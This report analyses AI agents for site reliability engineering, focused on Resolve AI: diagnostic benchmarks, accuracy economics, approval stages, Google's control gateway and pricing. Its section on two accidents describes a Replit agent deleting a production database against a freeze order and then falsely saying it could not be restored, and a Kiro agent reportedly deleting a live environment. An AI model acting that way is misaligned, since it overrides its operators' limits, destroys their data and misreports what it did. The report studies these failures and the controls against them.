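In live tests, the same fault can be mild in one run and severe in the next, so two agents may face different problems. *Cloud-OpsBench* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by breaking a live system once, recording the answers to the queries an agent might make, and replaying them. Its 754 cases cover 57 types of fault in two demonstration applications, an online shop and a train-ticket service. Across eleven models, the average share of correct diagnoses was 59% for the shop and 49% for the ticket service, and the best scores were 78% and 68%. The agents chose from lists of permitted components and faults, which makes the task easier than a real incident.

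They also checked whether each agent had gathered the evidence it needed. GPT-5 gave the right answer without complete evidence in 33.1% of the shop cases and 29.4% of the ticket cases. In the invented shop's incident, for example, it might have correctly blamed the connection setting because connection pools are a common cause of timeouts, without checking how many connections were open. The engineer would then have had no good reason to believe the diagnosis.

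When Wang and colleagues kept the model the same and changed the design of the agent around it, accuracy stayed about the same, though the completeness of the evidence and the cost varied a lot. They did not test Resolve AI's agents, but their result makes a twofold gain from an architecture redesign alone look unusual, so it would help to see the underlying rates.

### The latest scores

Artificial Analysis and IBM add new models to their test, ITBench-AA, so it has the most current public scores. The test has 59 incidents, 19 of them unpublished so that models can't have seen them in training. Each model searches a snapshot of files and lists the components it identifies as causes. If it misses any true cause, it scores zero. If it finds them all, its score is the share of its list that is correct. Suppose the payments component is the only true cause of an incident in a shop's software.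 Answering "payments" scores 100%, "payments and checkout" scores 50%, and "checkout" scores zero.

In May 2026 the best model, Claude Opus 4.7, scored 47%. By late November GPT-5.6 Sol led Artificial Analysis' *ITBench-AA Benchmark* with 56.2%, followed by Step 5 Preview with 55.6% and Gemini 3.8 Flash with 52.5%. The benchmark has so few incidents that these three are practically tied. OpenAI's newer GPT-6 Astra took the fewest steps per task but did not reach the top three, so a stronger general model does not necessarily diagnose better.

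Longer investigations did not improve accuracy. In May, GPT-5.5 scored 46% with an average of 31 steps, while Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 30% with an average of 83. Models that investigated longer often listed symptoms as causes.

Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 98.8% on Rootly AI Labs' *SRE-skills-bench*, a test of SRE tasks that require only knowledge. Coroot, an observability vendor, gave eleven models a short, prepared summary of the evidence from one incident, and Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 both found the cause and the right fix. Coroot's test covered only that incident, but these results suggest that current models can interpret good evidence and have more trouble collecting it. Resolve AI's connections and map are meant to solve that problem, and general benchmarks don't test them.

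### How closely the tests resemble production

| Test | What the agent works with | Main differences from a customer's production |
|---|---|---|
| OpenRCA | Recorded telemetry from enterprise systems | The agent gets the right half hour and can't query anything beyond the files |
| SREGym | A live system it can query and change | Small demonstration applications with deliberate faults |
| Cloud-OpsBench | Replayed answers to its queries | Two demonstration applications and a list of permitted answers |
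| ITBench-AA | Files from 59 incidents | Nothing changes while the agent works |

The most obvious difference between the benchmarks and a real company is scale. SREGym can run 139 services, while Kuaishou runs more than 200,000. A real company also has years of undocumented decisions, gaps in its telemetry and several unrelated problems at any moment. *SRE-Marathon* addresses the simultaneous problems with a system that runs continuously while faults overlap, some introduced by new releases. *CloudIR-Bench* uses real incidents from five large cloud systems, but the models read engineers' written reports, so somebody has already done much of the investigating.

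Production is easier in some ways, however. Many failures repeat, the agents can remember earlier ones, and an engineer can correct an agent during an investigation. Benchmark agents usually start with no experience of the system, so it is hard to say whether Resolve AI's customers should expect more or less than the 50% to 75% that good agents get in these tests.

An average may not apply to a particular customer. Hu (2026), in *Pooled Leaderboards Hide System-Specific Winners*, picked the method that did best across all but one of a set of systems, then tested it on the one left out. The chosen method was the worse one on up to five of 11 systems, and in one case the better method would have scored 24.8 percentage points higher. A buyer should test competing products on its own past incidents, as DoorDash and Salesforce apparently did.

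Datadog has come closest to a realistic test. It collected real incidents from hundreds of its own teams, had the people who responded label the causes, and scores its agent against those labels using archived telemetry. Datadog is testing its own product, but it uses real cases, whereas Resolve AI built its test cases to resemble real ones.

### Trials at companies

In August 2025 the database company ClickHouse tested five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, on telemetry from a demonstration application. The four scenarios included payment failures and cache errors. ClickHouse told the models only that users had reported issues and asked for the root cause, according to *The Reality Check*, a commentary on the trial. In *Can LLMs replace on call SREs today?*, Palacin and Brown (2025) concluded of root cause analysis (RCA) that "Autonomous RCA is not there yet" and that GPT-5 did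 no better than the other models. InfoQ (2025) reported that the models still showed promise as assistants.

The verdict from the 2025 trial is now old. SREGym's agents, using models from early 2026, found most injected faults without help. But *AI SRE agents* (Brown, 2026), a guide updated in July, still relied on the 2025 trial and recommended keeping a human involved.

The same guide reports that the website builder Wix uses agents on more than 30,000 alerts a month, with 90% accuracy on root causes. This is much higher than any root-cause score in the benchmarks above. Wix's alerts are probably easier to diagnose, since most alerts are routine. At Zscaler, only about 120 of 150,000 monthly alerts become incidents, so an agent that called every alert harmless would be right 99.9% of the time but miss every incident. Even at 90% accuracy, Wix's agents would give a wrong cause for about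 3,000 alerts a month. People at Wix still make every decision about repairs.

Anthropic has better access to Claude than any customer, and its reliability engineers are still on call for incidents. InfoQ reports that when Palcuie asked whether Claude fixes the company's incidents, the answer was "It's a no". According to a summary of The Register's account of Palcuie's talk at the QCon London conference, Claude spotted a fraud case that people would have missed, but it mistook the extra load from a broken cache for a shortage of capacity. A team that accepted that diagnosis would have added servers without fixing the cache.

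### When a wrong diagnosis costs more than it saves

Whether 60% accuracy is good enough depends on how much time a wrong diagnosis wastes compared with how much a correct one saves. If a correct diagnosis saves *g* minutes, a wrong one loses *l* minutes, and the agent is right with probability *p*, the average saving is *p* × *g* − (1 − *p*) × *l* minutes. This is positive when *p* is greater than *l* ÷ (*g* + *l*).

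In the shop, a correct diagnosis after three minutes saves 27 of the 30 minutes that engineers needed. If the agent wrongly blames the checkout release, the team loses 18 minutes and must start again: three minutes getting the answer, 12 undoing the release and three watching payments continue to fail. The agent therefore has to be right 40% of the time, or 18 ÷ (27 + 18), to break even. One that is right 60% of the time saves an average of nine minutes per incident, and one that is right 90% of the time saves 22.5.

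The break-even accuracy is higher for easy incidents. If the engineers could have found the cause in ten minutes, a correct diagnosis would save only seven, and the agent would have to be right 72% of the time to break even. In DoorDash's two-hour incident, a correct diagnosis could have saved 105 minutes. If a wrong one had wasted 30 minutes, an accuracy of 22% would have been enough. Agents are probably less accurate on hard incidents, but they also don't need to be as accurate to break even.

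These sums hold only if engineers always follow the agent. At DoorDash the engineer did not, so a correct diagnosis saved no time. Suppose the evidence helps the shop's engineers recognise some mistakes, so they act on 80% of correct diagnoses but only 40% of wrong ones. Ignoring the time spent reading diagnoses they don't act on, the average gain from a correct diagnosis falls to 21.6 minutes and the average loss from a wrong one to 7.2. The break-even accuracy drops from 40% to 25%. The incomplete evidence that Wang and colleagues found matters in practice because it makes wrong diagnoses harder to recognise.

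Admitting uncertainty can help even more. Compare two agents over 100 incidents like the shop's:

| | Always names a cause | Sometimes says it is unsure |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 50 | 45 |
| Wrong | 50 | 15 |
| Unsure | 0 | 40 |
| Minutes saved per incident | 4.5 | 8.3 |

The second agent withholds five correct answers and 35 wrong ones. The engineer spends three minutes reading each "unsure" report, yet the average time saved nearly doubles. The agent would still rank lower on most benchmarks because it gets fewer cases right. If its unsure reports also ruled out the checkout release, each would save 12 minutes of searching, or nine after subtracting the reading time, and the average saving would rise to 13 minutes.

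An agent should therefore name a cause only when that is likely to save more time than an inconclusive report would. If such a report saves *v* minutes, the agent needs to be at least (*l* + *v*) ÷ (*g* + *l*) confident. The threshold is 33% if the report wastes three minutes and 60% if it saves nine.

The agent's confidence also has to be accurate. Grafana's assistant gave its diagnosis a confidence of 0.91 and was right, but one case can't show whether nine in ten such diagnoses are right. Xanthos told VentureBeat that Resolve AI's bar for claiming an answer is "very high". In the shop, a bar of 90% would hold back many diagnoses that were worth acting on. That bar would make more sense if a mistaken repair could cause a second outage. If a wrong answer wasted 100 minutes instead of 18, a diagnosis would need 86% confidence to be worth acting on.

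## Letting agents change a running system

Undoing the harmless checkout release would have lost the shop 18 minutes, but some repairs do damage that lasts much longer. An agent that can only investigate wastes engineers' time when it is wrong, while the mistakes of one that can also change production affect customers directly.

### Common repairs and their risks

Most incidents end with one of a few standard actions. Before a company lets an agent take one of these actions on its own, it should know how far a mistake could spread (engineers call this the "blast radius") and whether anyone could reverse it.

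| Action | How far a mistake can spread | Can engineers reverse it? |
|---|---|---|
| Silence an alert | No effect on the software, but a real failure may go unnoticed | Yes, by lifting the silence |
| Propose a code fix | Nowhere until someone approves and releases it | Yes, by closing the proposal |
| Add capacity | The databases and services that the extra copies call | Yes, by removing the copies |
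| Undo a release | One service and everything that calls it | Usually, by releasing the newer version again |
| Restart a service | From one copy to all of them | No, a restart destroys unfinished work in memory |
| Change configuration | From one service to every region | The setting, yes; its effects, sometimes |
| Delete data | Everything that uses the data | Only from a backup |

The risk also depends on the circumstances. Chen, Pham and McAlister, writing for the search and observability company Elastic, give the example of a script that restarts a failed service. It works well when one machine fails, but if a configuration error brings down every machine at once, it can restart them repeatedly until the whole platform is down.

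Even undoing a release, the usual first response to a failure, is becoming riskier. When dozens of changes go out in quick succession, returning to the last good version may also remove later bug fixes and security patches. Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues call this the "Intervening Pull Request Problem" in *AI in SRE*, an account of how Google uses AI in its own operations. They recommend switching off only the faulty code or having AI write a small patch for it.

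### A correct diagnosis and a harmful repair

This could easily happen in the shop. Suppose an agent starts work at 14:04 and by 14:07 has correctly traced the problem to the change from 50 connections to 10. It has permission to edit the payments settings file, so it restores the 9:00 version from that morning, the last one known to be healthy. But at 11:30 a colleague had edited a different line in that file to stop some refunds from going out twice. Restoring the 9:00 version removes that fix too.

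By 14:13 every copy of payments has its 50 connections back, and by 14:21 the backlog is gone. An agent that checks only the original alerts would report success, 39 minutes earlier than the engineers managed, but some customers are again getting their refunds twice. If 300 of them receive an extra $40 on average before anyone notices, the shop has paid out $12,000 by mistake. Restoring the 11:30 edit stops the duplicate refunds, but somebody still has to ask the customers for the money back.

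Changing only the one line, from 10 to 50, would have done no harm. An engineer who saw both changed lines before approving the repair might have asked about the second. If she had seen only a button marked "restore payments settings", she would probably have clicked it.

### Who gives permission

Resolve AI describes three stages on the way to agents that run production: "AI-assisted", "human-in-the-loop" and "human-on-the-loop". They differ mainly in who decides on a change.

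In the AI-assisted stage, the agent investigates and engineers decide what to do. The agent needs only read access, which is the default for Resolve AI's investigations. An engineer makes the repair under her own name with her usual tools, so the company's ordinary change records cover it, and she can undo it like any other change. The records may not show that she followed an agent's advice, which would make it harder to learn from bad advice later.

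The Amazon Web Services (AWS) team behind the AI coding tool Kiro works roughly this way. *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) reports that 96.9% of the team's agent's tool calls only read data, and that the agent has read-only access to AWS accounts. When an alarm went off at 2:33 one Sunday morning, the agent posted a diagnosis and a recommended action in under 14 minutes, and the on-call engineer then decided what to do.

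With a human in the loop, the agent proposes a specific action and carries it out if someone approves. Resolve AI's *Mitigation Actions* describes how this works for silencing alerts. The customer supplies credentials that allow changes. The language model never has access to them, and only a separate program can use them after a person clicks "approve". Each credential has narrow permissions, so one for muting alerts can't restart a server. The system records who proposed each action, who approved or rejected it, when, and what it affected. Engineers can revoke a silence at any time, and unanswered proposals expire. For code, the agent prepares a pull request, which engineers can later reverse like any other code change.

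Other companies have built similar systems for themselves. At the online legal service LegalZoom, an agent drafts a correction to a customer's record and posts it in Slack with two buttons, according to LegalZoom's *Earning the Right to Act*. Salesforce, a Resolve AI customer, has its own system in which agents prepare repairs that engineers start with one click.

According to Resolve AI's *What it takes to let an agent take action in production*, the agent has its own identity in the customer's systems, and the record ties each approved action to both the agent and the approver. CNCF's *What a room full of senior SREs confirmed about the trust gap* (2026) recommends also recording the data the agent saw, the policies in force, the model version, the hypotheses the agent rejected and the outcome. The shop could use this fuller record to find out why its agent chose the 9:00 version, but the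 record would not recover the missing $12,000.

Approval protects a company only if the approver pays attention. In slides for a 2026 conference on SRE, Budichenko argues that human-in-the-loop doesn't work because people rubber-stamp what the AI suggests. That is too sweeping, but the danger is real, and approval rates don't help much in detecting it. Resolve AI's dashboard shows customers what percentage of proposals they approved, but a figure of 98% could mean that the proposals are excellent or that engineers approve them without checking. A company could find out which by occasionally including a proposal it knows to be wrong.

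With a human on the loop, the agent acts on its own within limits that people set beforehand, and people handle the exceptions. Resolve AI distinguishes between hard limits, which forbid certain actions, and softer limits, which an AI applies using information about the customer. Customers can adjust the hard limits most directly, and can turn off automatic actions altogether. Hard limits are the more dependable protection because they still hold when the model's judgment is wrong, including when misleading text in the telemetry caused the error.

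Nobody approves each action at this stage, so the log has to show which rule allowed it. Before the agent acts, the company also needs to have a way to reverse the action. Revoking a silence takes one click, but a script that changes a database may need a second script to undo it. Vanlightly's *Remediation* recommends writing every operation to a journal before applying it, which would at least let the shop find out which customers got two refunds. It also recommends keeping old versions of data and storing backups that agents can't alter.

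### What waiting for approval costs

In the shop, approval would be quick. The agent has its diagnosis at 14:07, and the engineer reaches her laptop at 14:10. If she needs two minutes to read the proposal, the repair starts at 14:12, so waiting for her makes the outage five minutes longer.

Suppose a harmful repair that she would have caught adds 60 minutes to the incident. Acting without her then saves time on average only if fewer than about one repair in 13 is harmful, since 5 ÷ (5 + 60) is 7.7%. If she slept through the page and the repair had to wait half an hour, the limit would rise to one in three. The case for automatic repair is much stronger at night, or for companies whose engineers are slow to respond. It is also stronger for actions that are easy to reverse, because a mistake adds less than an hour. This helps explain why Resolve AI started with silencing alerts.

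### The 80% aim and the 2026 forecast

When Resolve AI launched in October 2024, Xanthos wrote that it aimed to resolve 80% of alerts and incidents without human intervention. In February 2026, he told Grafana Labs that agents might resolve most incidents automatically by the end of the year. In Forbes' *This $1.5 Billion AI Startup Steps In When Software Breaks* (2026), published in April, he said the company was "still in this human-in-the-loop process" but moving beyond it. A month later, he told VentureBeat that agents would start taking most actions automatically that year.

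The capabilities described in the product's documentation fell well short of these forecasts. In June, the product still required human approval for every action, according to the documentation. Alert silencing was the only type of action listed as supported, although the introduction also mentioned reverting a suspect code change. The default setting was unclear, because one passage described silencing as enabled for every customer and another described all actions as disabled.

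By late November, customers could let agents do more. Resolve AI's *Your on-call engineers start every shift with answers, not alerts* describes agents that silence alerts and run GitHub Actions, automated scripts that many companies use to test and release software. Engineers can approve what the agents do or let them handle known patterns alone, but engineers make the final decision on serious problems. Letting agents run GitHub Actions could be a big step, since such a script can do almost anything, including undoing a release. How much an agent can repair or break depends on which scripts the customer lets it run.

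Resolve AI has not published the share of actions or incidents that its agents handle without approval. One customer it quotes calls self-healing systems "the North Star", which suggests they are still some way off. In McKinsey's *Resolve AI CEO Spiros Xanthos*, Xanthos says he sees a lot of interest in triage and investigation "rather than automated remediation", because the first two carry less risk. Engineers at an AWS event in June wanted to decide what an agent may do on its own, according to Resolve AI (2026).

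The 80% aim could be met and the May forecast could come true even if the agents rarely repaired anything. So few of Zscaler's alerts become incidents that an agent there could reach 80% by dismissing harmless ones, and most of the actions agents take could be silencing alerts. Xanthos's February forecast is much harder to fulfill because it concerned incidents, and by early December there was no public evidence that it had come true.

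Other vendors are cautious too. In September Datadog offered actions such as undoing a release on Kubernetes or rebooting a server, but its autonomous remediation was still in preview. Microsoft lets customers of its Azure cloud either approve each action or let the agent act alone, but it blocks the agent from deleting anything in either mode.

### Google's levels and its safety gateway

Google runs its own agents in production and has published a detailed account of the controls. Papapanagiotou and colleagues define five levels of autonomy:

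| Level | Investigates | Approves | Carries out the repair | Handles complex repairs in several steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | Human | Human | Human | Human |
| L1 | Software | Human | Human | Human |
| L2 | Software | Human | Software | Human |
| L3 | Software | Software | Software | Human |
| L4 | Software | Software | Software | Software |

Resolve AI's three stages correspond roughly to L1, L2 and L3. Google's agent, AI Operator, works at L2 for critical operations, where an engineer must accept its repair, and at L3 for minor incidents, where it acts alone. After a repair, it waits to see whether the alert clears. If it doesn't, the agent investigates again, and it hands the incident to an engineer if it can't find the cause.

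AI Operator can't change production directly. It sends each request to a gateway called Actus, which runs ordinary software checks in a fixed order, whatever the model has concluded. Actus first does a dry run, which predicts the effects of the action without carrying it out. It also checks that the action relates to an open incident and doesn't clash with another action in progress. If the risk looks high, Actus asks a human to approve an action that would otherwise run automatically. For example, moving traffic away from a group of machines may be safe on a quiet night but dangerous when the rest of the region is at its peak. Engineers also have a "Red Button" that pauses every agent's actions or withdraws permission for automatic repairs across the company.

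In the shop, a dry run would have listed both changed lines. The gateway would have had no information about what the refund line was for, but it could have had a rule that sends an engineer any repair that changes more than the diagnosis calls for. Checking afterwards whether the alert had cleared would not have caught the mistake.

Google promotes an agent to a higher level only after it has done well on past incidents for which engineers verified the right repair. An answer of "roll back" counts only if it names the exact program and version. Papapanagiotou and colleagues report that AI Operator has run on thousands of incidents, but they don't say how often it was right or how many repairs it made alone.

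Google does report how much advice helped. In a controlled comparison, showing its engineers an AI-written hypothesis cut the average time to mitigate an incident by 10%, far below the figures in Resolve AI's case studies. Other companies might gain more, since Google's engineers already had good tools, but those case studies had no control group.

### Two agents that damaged production

The two best-known accidents so far involved coding agents unrelated to Resolve AI. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software founders, was building an application with an agent from the coding company Replit. He had told the agent to make no more changes, but it deleted his production database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies. Lemkin wrote on X that the agent then told him he couldn't restore the data, but this turned out to be wrong.

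Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, who is a seed investor in Resolve AI, called the deletion unacceptable. He announced that Replit would automatically separate development and production databases, make backups easier to restore, and add a mode that lets the agent plan but not change anything. These changes were sensible because Lemkin's freeze had been only an instruction, and the agent still had the access it needed to violate it.

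The AWS case is more disputed. In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that a 13-hour interruption in December 2025 had followed changes by Kiro, the coding tool whose team now gives its triage agent only read access to AWS accounts. The newspaper's sources said engineers had let Kiro resolve a problem, and it chose to delete and recreate the environment it was working on.

Amazon replied that the cause was user error, not AI. It said that an engineer's role had broader permissions than intended, and that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual change. It added that the interruption affected only a tool for analysing cloud costs, in one region, and that Kiro asks for authorisation by default. Amazon has since required a second person to review access to production.

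The two accounts are compatible. The permissions made the deletion possible, and the agent chose it, if the newspaper's sources are right. An engineer with the same permissions could have done the same, but most would hesitate before deleting a live environment to fix a problem in it. Amazon's remedy also addresses the permissions. In June Anoop Deoras, who directs applied science for AI agents at AWS, told Fortune (2026) that without proper guardrails "we may be flying blind". A deletion block like Microsoft's would have prevented both accidents if it had covered the tools these agents were using.

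## Demand, revenue and competitors

Resolve AI's investors argue that coding agents produce code faster than engineers can maintain it, so companies will have more bugs and alerts, and more reason to buy an AI SRE. Whether Resolve AI can justify its $1 billion valuation depends on how far they are right, what customers will pay, and how much of the business goes to competitors.

### Where the 70% comes from

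Lightspeed's claim that engineers already spent roughly 70% of their time on production appears to come from Xanthos. According to VentureBeat, he estimated on the Stack Overflow Podcast in October 2025 that engineers spend more than 70% of their time maintaining and troubleshooting production systems. Lightspeed repeated the number four months later and wrote that it applied to the period before AI coding tools. Two of Resolve AI's marketing staff, Sahota and Krovvidi, used it again in July 2026 in *Six reasons DIY agents fail at incident root cause analysis*. VentureBeat mentions no survey or time records behind the estimate.

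The figure also covers much more than investigating incidents. Sahota and Krovvidi's list includes scaling infrastructure, patching vulnerabilities and updating runbooks. *AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports a survey that allows a rough comparison. In July and August 2026, Undo, which sells debugging tools, questioned 300 senior engineering leaders at large American and British companies with complex software. They said their engineers spent an average of 16.9 hours a week debugging and 9.8 hours producing code. Debugging takes up 63% of those 26.7 hours but only 42% of a 40-hour week, and some of it happens before the code reaches production.

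A contract could pay for itself even if engineers spend much less than 70% of their time on production. Suppose a company has 200 engineers who cost $200,000 each. If production takes 70% of their time, the company spends $28 million a year on it, and a $1 million contract pays for itself by saving 3.6% of that. If the true share is 30%, the contract has to save 8.3% of $12 million, which is still a modest target if the agents do save time.

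### What Google's surveys found

The largest survey on AI and software failures comes from DORA, a Google Cloud research programme that has studied software teams for more than a decade. DORA has no stake in Resolve AI, though Google sells AI coding tools. It surveyed nearly 5,000 technology professionals between 13 June and 21 July 2025 (Salva, 2025, *How are developers using AI?*). According to DORA's *2025 State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025), 95% relied on AI and more than 80% believed it had made them more productive, while 30% had little or no trust in the code it wrote. Google Cloud (2025) reported that AI adoption was still associated with less stable software delivery.

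"Stable" has a narrow meaning here. RedMonk (2025) explains that DORA uses two measures. The change failure rate is the share of releases that fail, and the rework rate is the share of releases that teams had not planned and made only because something went wrong in production. Since 2024 DORA has counted the time it takes to restore service as part of a team's speed instead. Teams using AI did better on that measure, according to ADTmag's *What 2025 DORA Report Means for Developers* (2025). A team can therefore become less stable in DORA's sense without any more downtime, as an invented example shows:

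| | Before AI | With AI, same number of releases | With AI, twice the releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Releases a month | 200 | 200 | 400 |
| Change failure rate | 5% | 6% | 6% |
| Failed releases | 10 | 12 | 24 |
| Minutes to restore service | 60 | 50 | 50 |
| Total minutes of failure | 600 | 600 | 1,200 |

In the middle column, faster recovery cancels out the extra failures. In the last column, most of the damage comes from the number of releases. Resolve AI's sales depend mainly on the number of failed releases, because each one needs an investigation. The premise could therefore hold even if AI-written code were no more likely to fail than other code.

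DORA's result is still weak evidence of a crisis. The survey can't show that AI caused the instability, since teams under pressure to ship quickly may both use more AI and break more things. DORA also measured effects in standard deviations, which don't translate into a number of outages. Nathen Harvey, who leads the programme, told TechTarget that the improvements associated with AI were not huge. The survey responses are from mid-2025 and describe an earlier generation of coding tools.

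Results varied a lot between teams. Google Cloud found gains among teams whose services are loosely connected and who learn quickly when a change goes wrong, but little or no benefit where systems are tightly connected and processes are slow. It attributes instability to making more changes without good automated tests and version control. According to DevOps Paradox's podcast episode *What the DORA AI ROI Report Really Says* (2026), DORA's May 2026 report on the financial return from AI describes a dip in productivity in the first one to three months before output climbs, and similarly warns that AI multiplies the problems of organisations with weak reviews and unclear workflows. Such companies may need an AI SRE more than others, but they could also reduce their failures by improving their tests.

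A company's own failure rate can be misleading too. Suppose a team makes 100 planned releases, 10 of which fail, and an agent repairs each failure with two small releases that work. The change failure rate drops from 10% to 8.3% (10 ÷ 120), although customers experienced the same ten failures. *How AI Changes DevOps Performance* (2026), a simulation study, warns managers against treating a falling change failure rate as proof that AI is helping unless planned releases and failure intensity also improve. A buyer of Resolve AI's agents should therefore track incidents and customer downtime.

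### How much more code reaches production

Some companies are making far more code changes. Spotify's monthly total more than doubled as its engineers adopted AI, according to InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026). Spotify reviewed its reliability controls and changed its testing, observability and ability to undo releases. Gametime, a ticket seller and Resolve AI customer, reports on Resolve AI's blog that it produces code three times as fast with AI.

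These companies may be unusual. CircleCI, whose service builds and tests software automatically, analysed 28 million runs in 2026. *Don't Panic* (Meiss, 2026), presented at a software conference, reports that overall throughput was 59% higher than a year earlier, but only 4% higher for the median team and no higher for the bottom quarter. The top 5% of teams accounted for almost all of the growth. In Undo's survey, 79% of leaders said their release cycles were no faster than before AI.

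Human reviewers are one likely reason. An October survey by JetBrains, which makes programming tools, found that teams were under pressure from the number of AI-written changes they had to review (Pogorelec, 2026, *AI-generated changes create review bottlenecks in software delivery*). Changes can't break production while they are waiting for review. If companies let AI review more of the code, the queue will shorten and more changes will reach production, which would help Resolve AI.

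*AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (2026) compared open-source projects that adopted coding agents as their first visible AI tool with projects that already used AI in their code editors. Only the first group sped up substantially. In the second, the number of commits (saved changes) rose by 16% to 28% around the time of adoption, then fell, and by the sixth month was about 35% below the level expected without agents. Open-source volunteers have different reasons to write code than company employees do, so companies may not see the same decline. But the result suggests that an increase in code right after adoption is a poor guide to long-term output.

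Demand for AI SREs therefore probably depends on a minority of companies whose output has grown very quickly. That suits Resolve AI, which sells expensive contracts to large technology companies, but those companies also have the engineers to build their own agents.

### Whether AI-written code fails more often

In Undo's survey, 81% of the leaders linked at least one production incident or outage in the previous six months to AI coding tools. The figure could be this high even if AI-written code is no worse than the rest. If AI writes a third of a company's code and the company has five code-related incidents in six months, there would then be an 87% chance (1 − (2/3)⁵) that at least one incident comes from AI-written code. The survey would have to compare failure rates for AI-written and human-written code to show a difference.

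The leaders also estimated that 35% of AI-generated code reaches production before engineers fully understand it. This fits Xanthos's argument to VentureBeat that people are less familiar with the code they now have to maintain. In the shop, the engineer needed a colleague from the payments team to find the fault. If AI had written the payments code and nobody had read it closely, that colleague would have been much less help.

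But 93% of the leaders also said that an AI hallucination had led someone to the wrong root cause. Resolve AI could use this to argue that companies need a more careful system than a general chatbot, while a sceptical buyer could take it as a reason to distrust AI diagnosis altogether. The question doesn't show how often this happened. Undo, like Resolve AI, also benefits if companies worry about bugs.

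Measurements of the code also point to a problem. *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* found greater maintainability risks after projects adopted agents, whether or not they had used AI before. *A Few Pages of Markdown* (2026) reports that a separate study of open-source projects by He and colleagues found 30% more warnings and a 41% increase in complexity. More complex code takes longer to understand during an outage. Still, a warning only indicates a possible problem, and most will never lead to an outage.

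Other findings are more favorable to coding agents. *A Few Pages of Markdown* links a smaller loss of quality to project files that tell agents how to work there, which take little effort to write. It also cites controlled studies that found no significant rise in security vulnerabilities, and one in which maintainers accepted 84% of the changes that agents proposed, though acceptance doesn't prove quality. *When AI Agents Touch CI/CD Configurations* (2026) looked at agents' edits to the scripts that build and test software. Mistakes there could easily have caused failures, but the success rate of builds differed by just 0.72 percentage points between proposals that edited the scripts and those that did not. The rate varied far more between agents, with gaps of 19 to 26 points.

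All of these studies measure the code or the build, which come before production. There is fairly good evidence that AI coding leaves engineers with more complicated and less familiar code, but much weaker evidence that it has increased outages across the industry. The evidence on outages rests largely on correlations and on surveys by companies that sell a remedy. Better coding models could also weaken the premise by making fewer mistakes, although companies may respond by releasing even more code.

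### Paying in credits

Customers buy credits from Resolve AI and use them when its agents do work. Xanthos told VentureBeat that this pricing is "outcome-based" and that only troubleshooting an alert consumes credits. Customers don't pay for each engineer who has an account, as they would with much business software.

The label is generous. An outcome for the customer would be a correct diagnosis or a shorter outage, but on Xanthos's description an investigation consumes credits because the agents performed it. Usage-based would be a more accurate name. To see the difference, suppose a customer orders 1,000 investigations. One vendor charges $50 for each, and another charges $83.33 for each correct diagnosis, so their bills match if 60% are correct:

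| Correct diagnoses | Bill at $50 per investigation | Bill at $83.33 per correct diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | $50,000 | $33,333 |
| 600 | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| 900 | $50,000 | $75,000 |

Customers bear the cost of mistakes if they pay for the work done, and the vendor bears it if they pay only for correct diagnoses. A vendor confident in its accuracy might prefer to be paid for correct diagnoses, but someone would have to decide which ones were correct, and engineers often disagree about root causes. The customer would have a reason to dispute good answers, and the vendor would have a reason to defend bad ones. Paying for work is easier to administer, which is probably why Resolve AI chose it.

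Credits also give the company mixed incentives. It earns more when a customer has more alerts to investigate, yet a good product should silence useless alerts and catch bad releases early. If the agents halved a customer's investigations, the credits would last twice as long, and the customer might buy fewer next time. Background agents help offset this because customers spend credits on their work too. Xanthos said that leaving them on doesn't in itself add to the cost, since most of their tasks start only when something happens, such as a code change. A company that makes 400 releases a month could still trigger a lot of tasks.

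### The $5 million alternative

Resolve AI tells prospective customers that building a similar system themselves would cost more. Sahota and Krovvidi's post of 14 July 2026 prices this for a company with 200 engineers in a regulated industry. The total comes to about $5 million in the first year and $4 million a year after that:

| Item | First-year estimate | What it pays for |
|---|---|---|
| People | $1.8M | Five people for three months, then the equivalent of 2.25 full-time engineers |
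| Evaluation | $1.8M | A test platform, another 2.25 engineers and computing |
| Infrastructure | $1.2M | Servers, storage and data transfer |
| Operations tools | $350,000 | Observability, security and compliance |
| Model tokens | Under $100,000 | The language models' work |

A prototype that solves one incident is easy to build, but the post is right that a company can't tell whether a new model makes its agent better or worse without a set of incidents with known causes. Someone also has to keep the map current and control what the agent may do. This is the work that inexperienced teams most often forget. Sahota and Krovvidi expect another 18 to 36 months of work before such a system can act without supervision.

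Some of the amounts look high. Once the system is running, the estimate leaves roughly $2.3 million for 4.5 engineers, or more than $500,000 each. The infrastructure item, at $1.2 million a year, is harder to justify. With the hundred investigations a month in the post's own example, it comes to $1,000 per investigation, compared with about $60 for tokens. An agent that mostly queries tools the company already runs shouldn't need so much. The operations item is also slightly off, since three sets of tools at 15% of infrastructure spending each would cost $540,000.

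The estimate also assumes that the buyer wants everything Resolve AI offers. A company could instead settle for two engineers at $400,000 each, $100,000 of infrastructure and $100,000 of tokens. That would cost $1 million a year, about the same as one of the seven-figure contracts that Lightspeed mentions. The system would be less capable, but it would fit the company's tools and the company would control it. Resolve AI's customers also pay, on top of the contract, for the time their engineers spend connecting the tools, correcting the memory and reviewing proposals. The post doesn't compare its $5 million with the price of Resolve AI's product.

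#### Three different token bills

In May, Xanthos told VentureBeat that a company building its own version with Claude Opus or GPT-5.4 would spend "a lot more in tokens" than it would pay Resolve AI. In July, Resolve AI wrote on its blog that the token bill for a mid-size company would be below $100,000 a year and would be the smallest cost. If both claims were true of the same customer, Resolve AI would be charging less than $100,000 a year, far below the contracts that Lightspeed described. Resolve AI's sales page *Building your own agents for on-call and incidents?*, however, warns that token costs grow into "seven digit invoices".

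The three are consistent only if they assume different customers or different designs. The July figure is for a system that retrieves only the data it needs, while Xanthos may have measured one that feeds everything to the most expensive model. A very large company could also spend $1 million a year on a system that retrieves data selectively, since at $60 per alert that would cover about 1,400 investigations a month.

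CNCF (2026) describes a small team that spends roughly $12 a month on a setup based on HolmesGPT, an open-source agent, with each investigation costing about $0.04. The team combines about 40 daily alerts into 12 investigations. Its engineers read each summary in under two minutes, whereas manual triage took them 15 to 20, saving them around three hours a day. In about 40% of investigations, the agent matches a familiar fault to a runbook and the cause is obvious.

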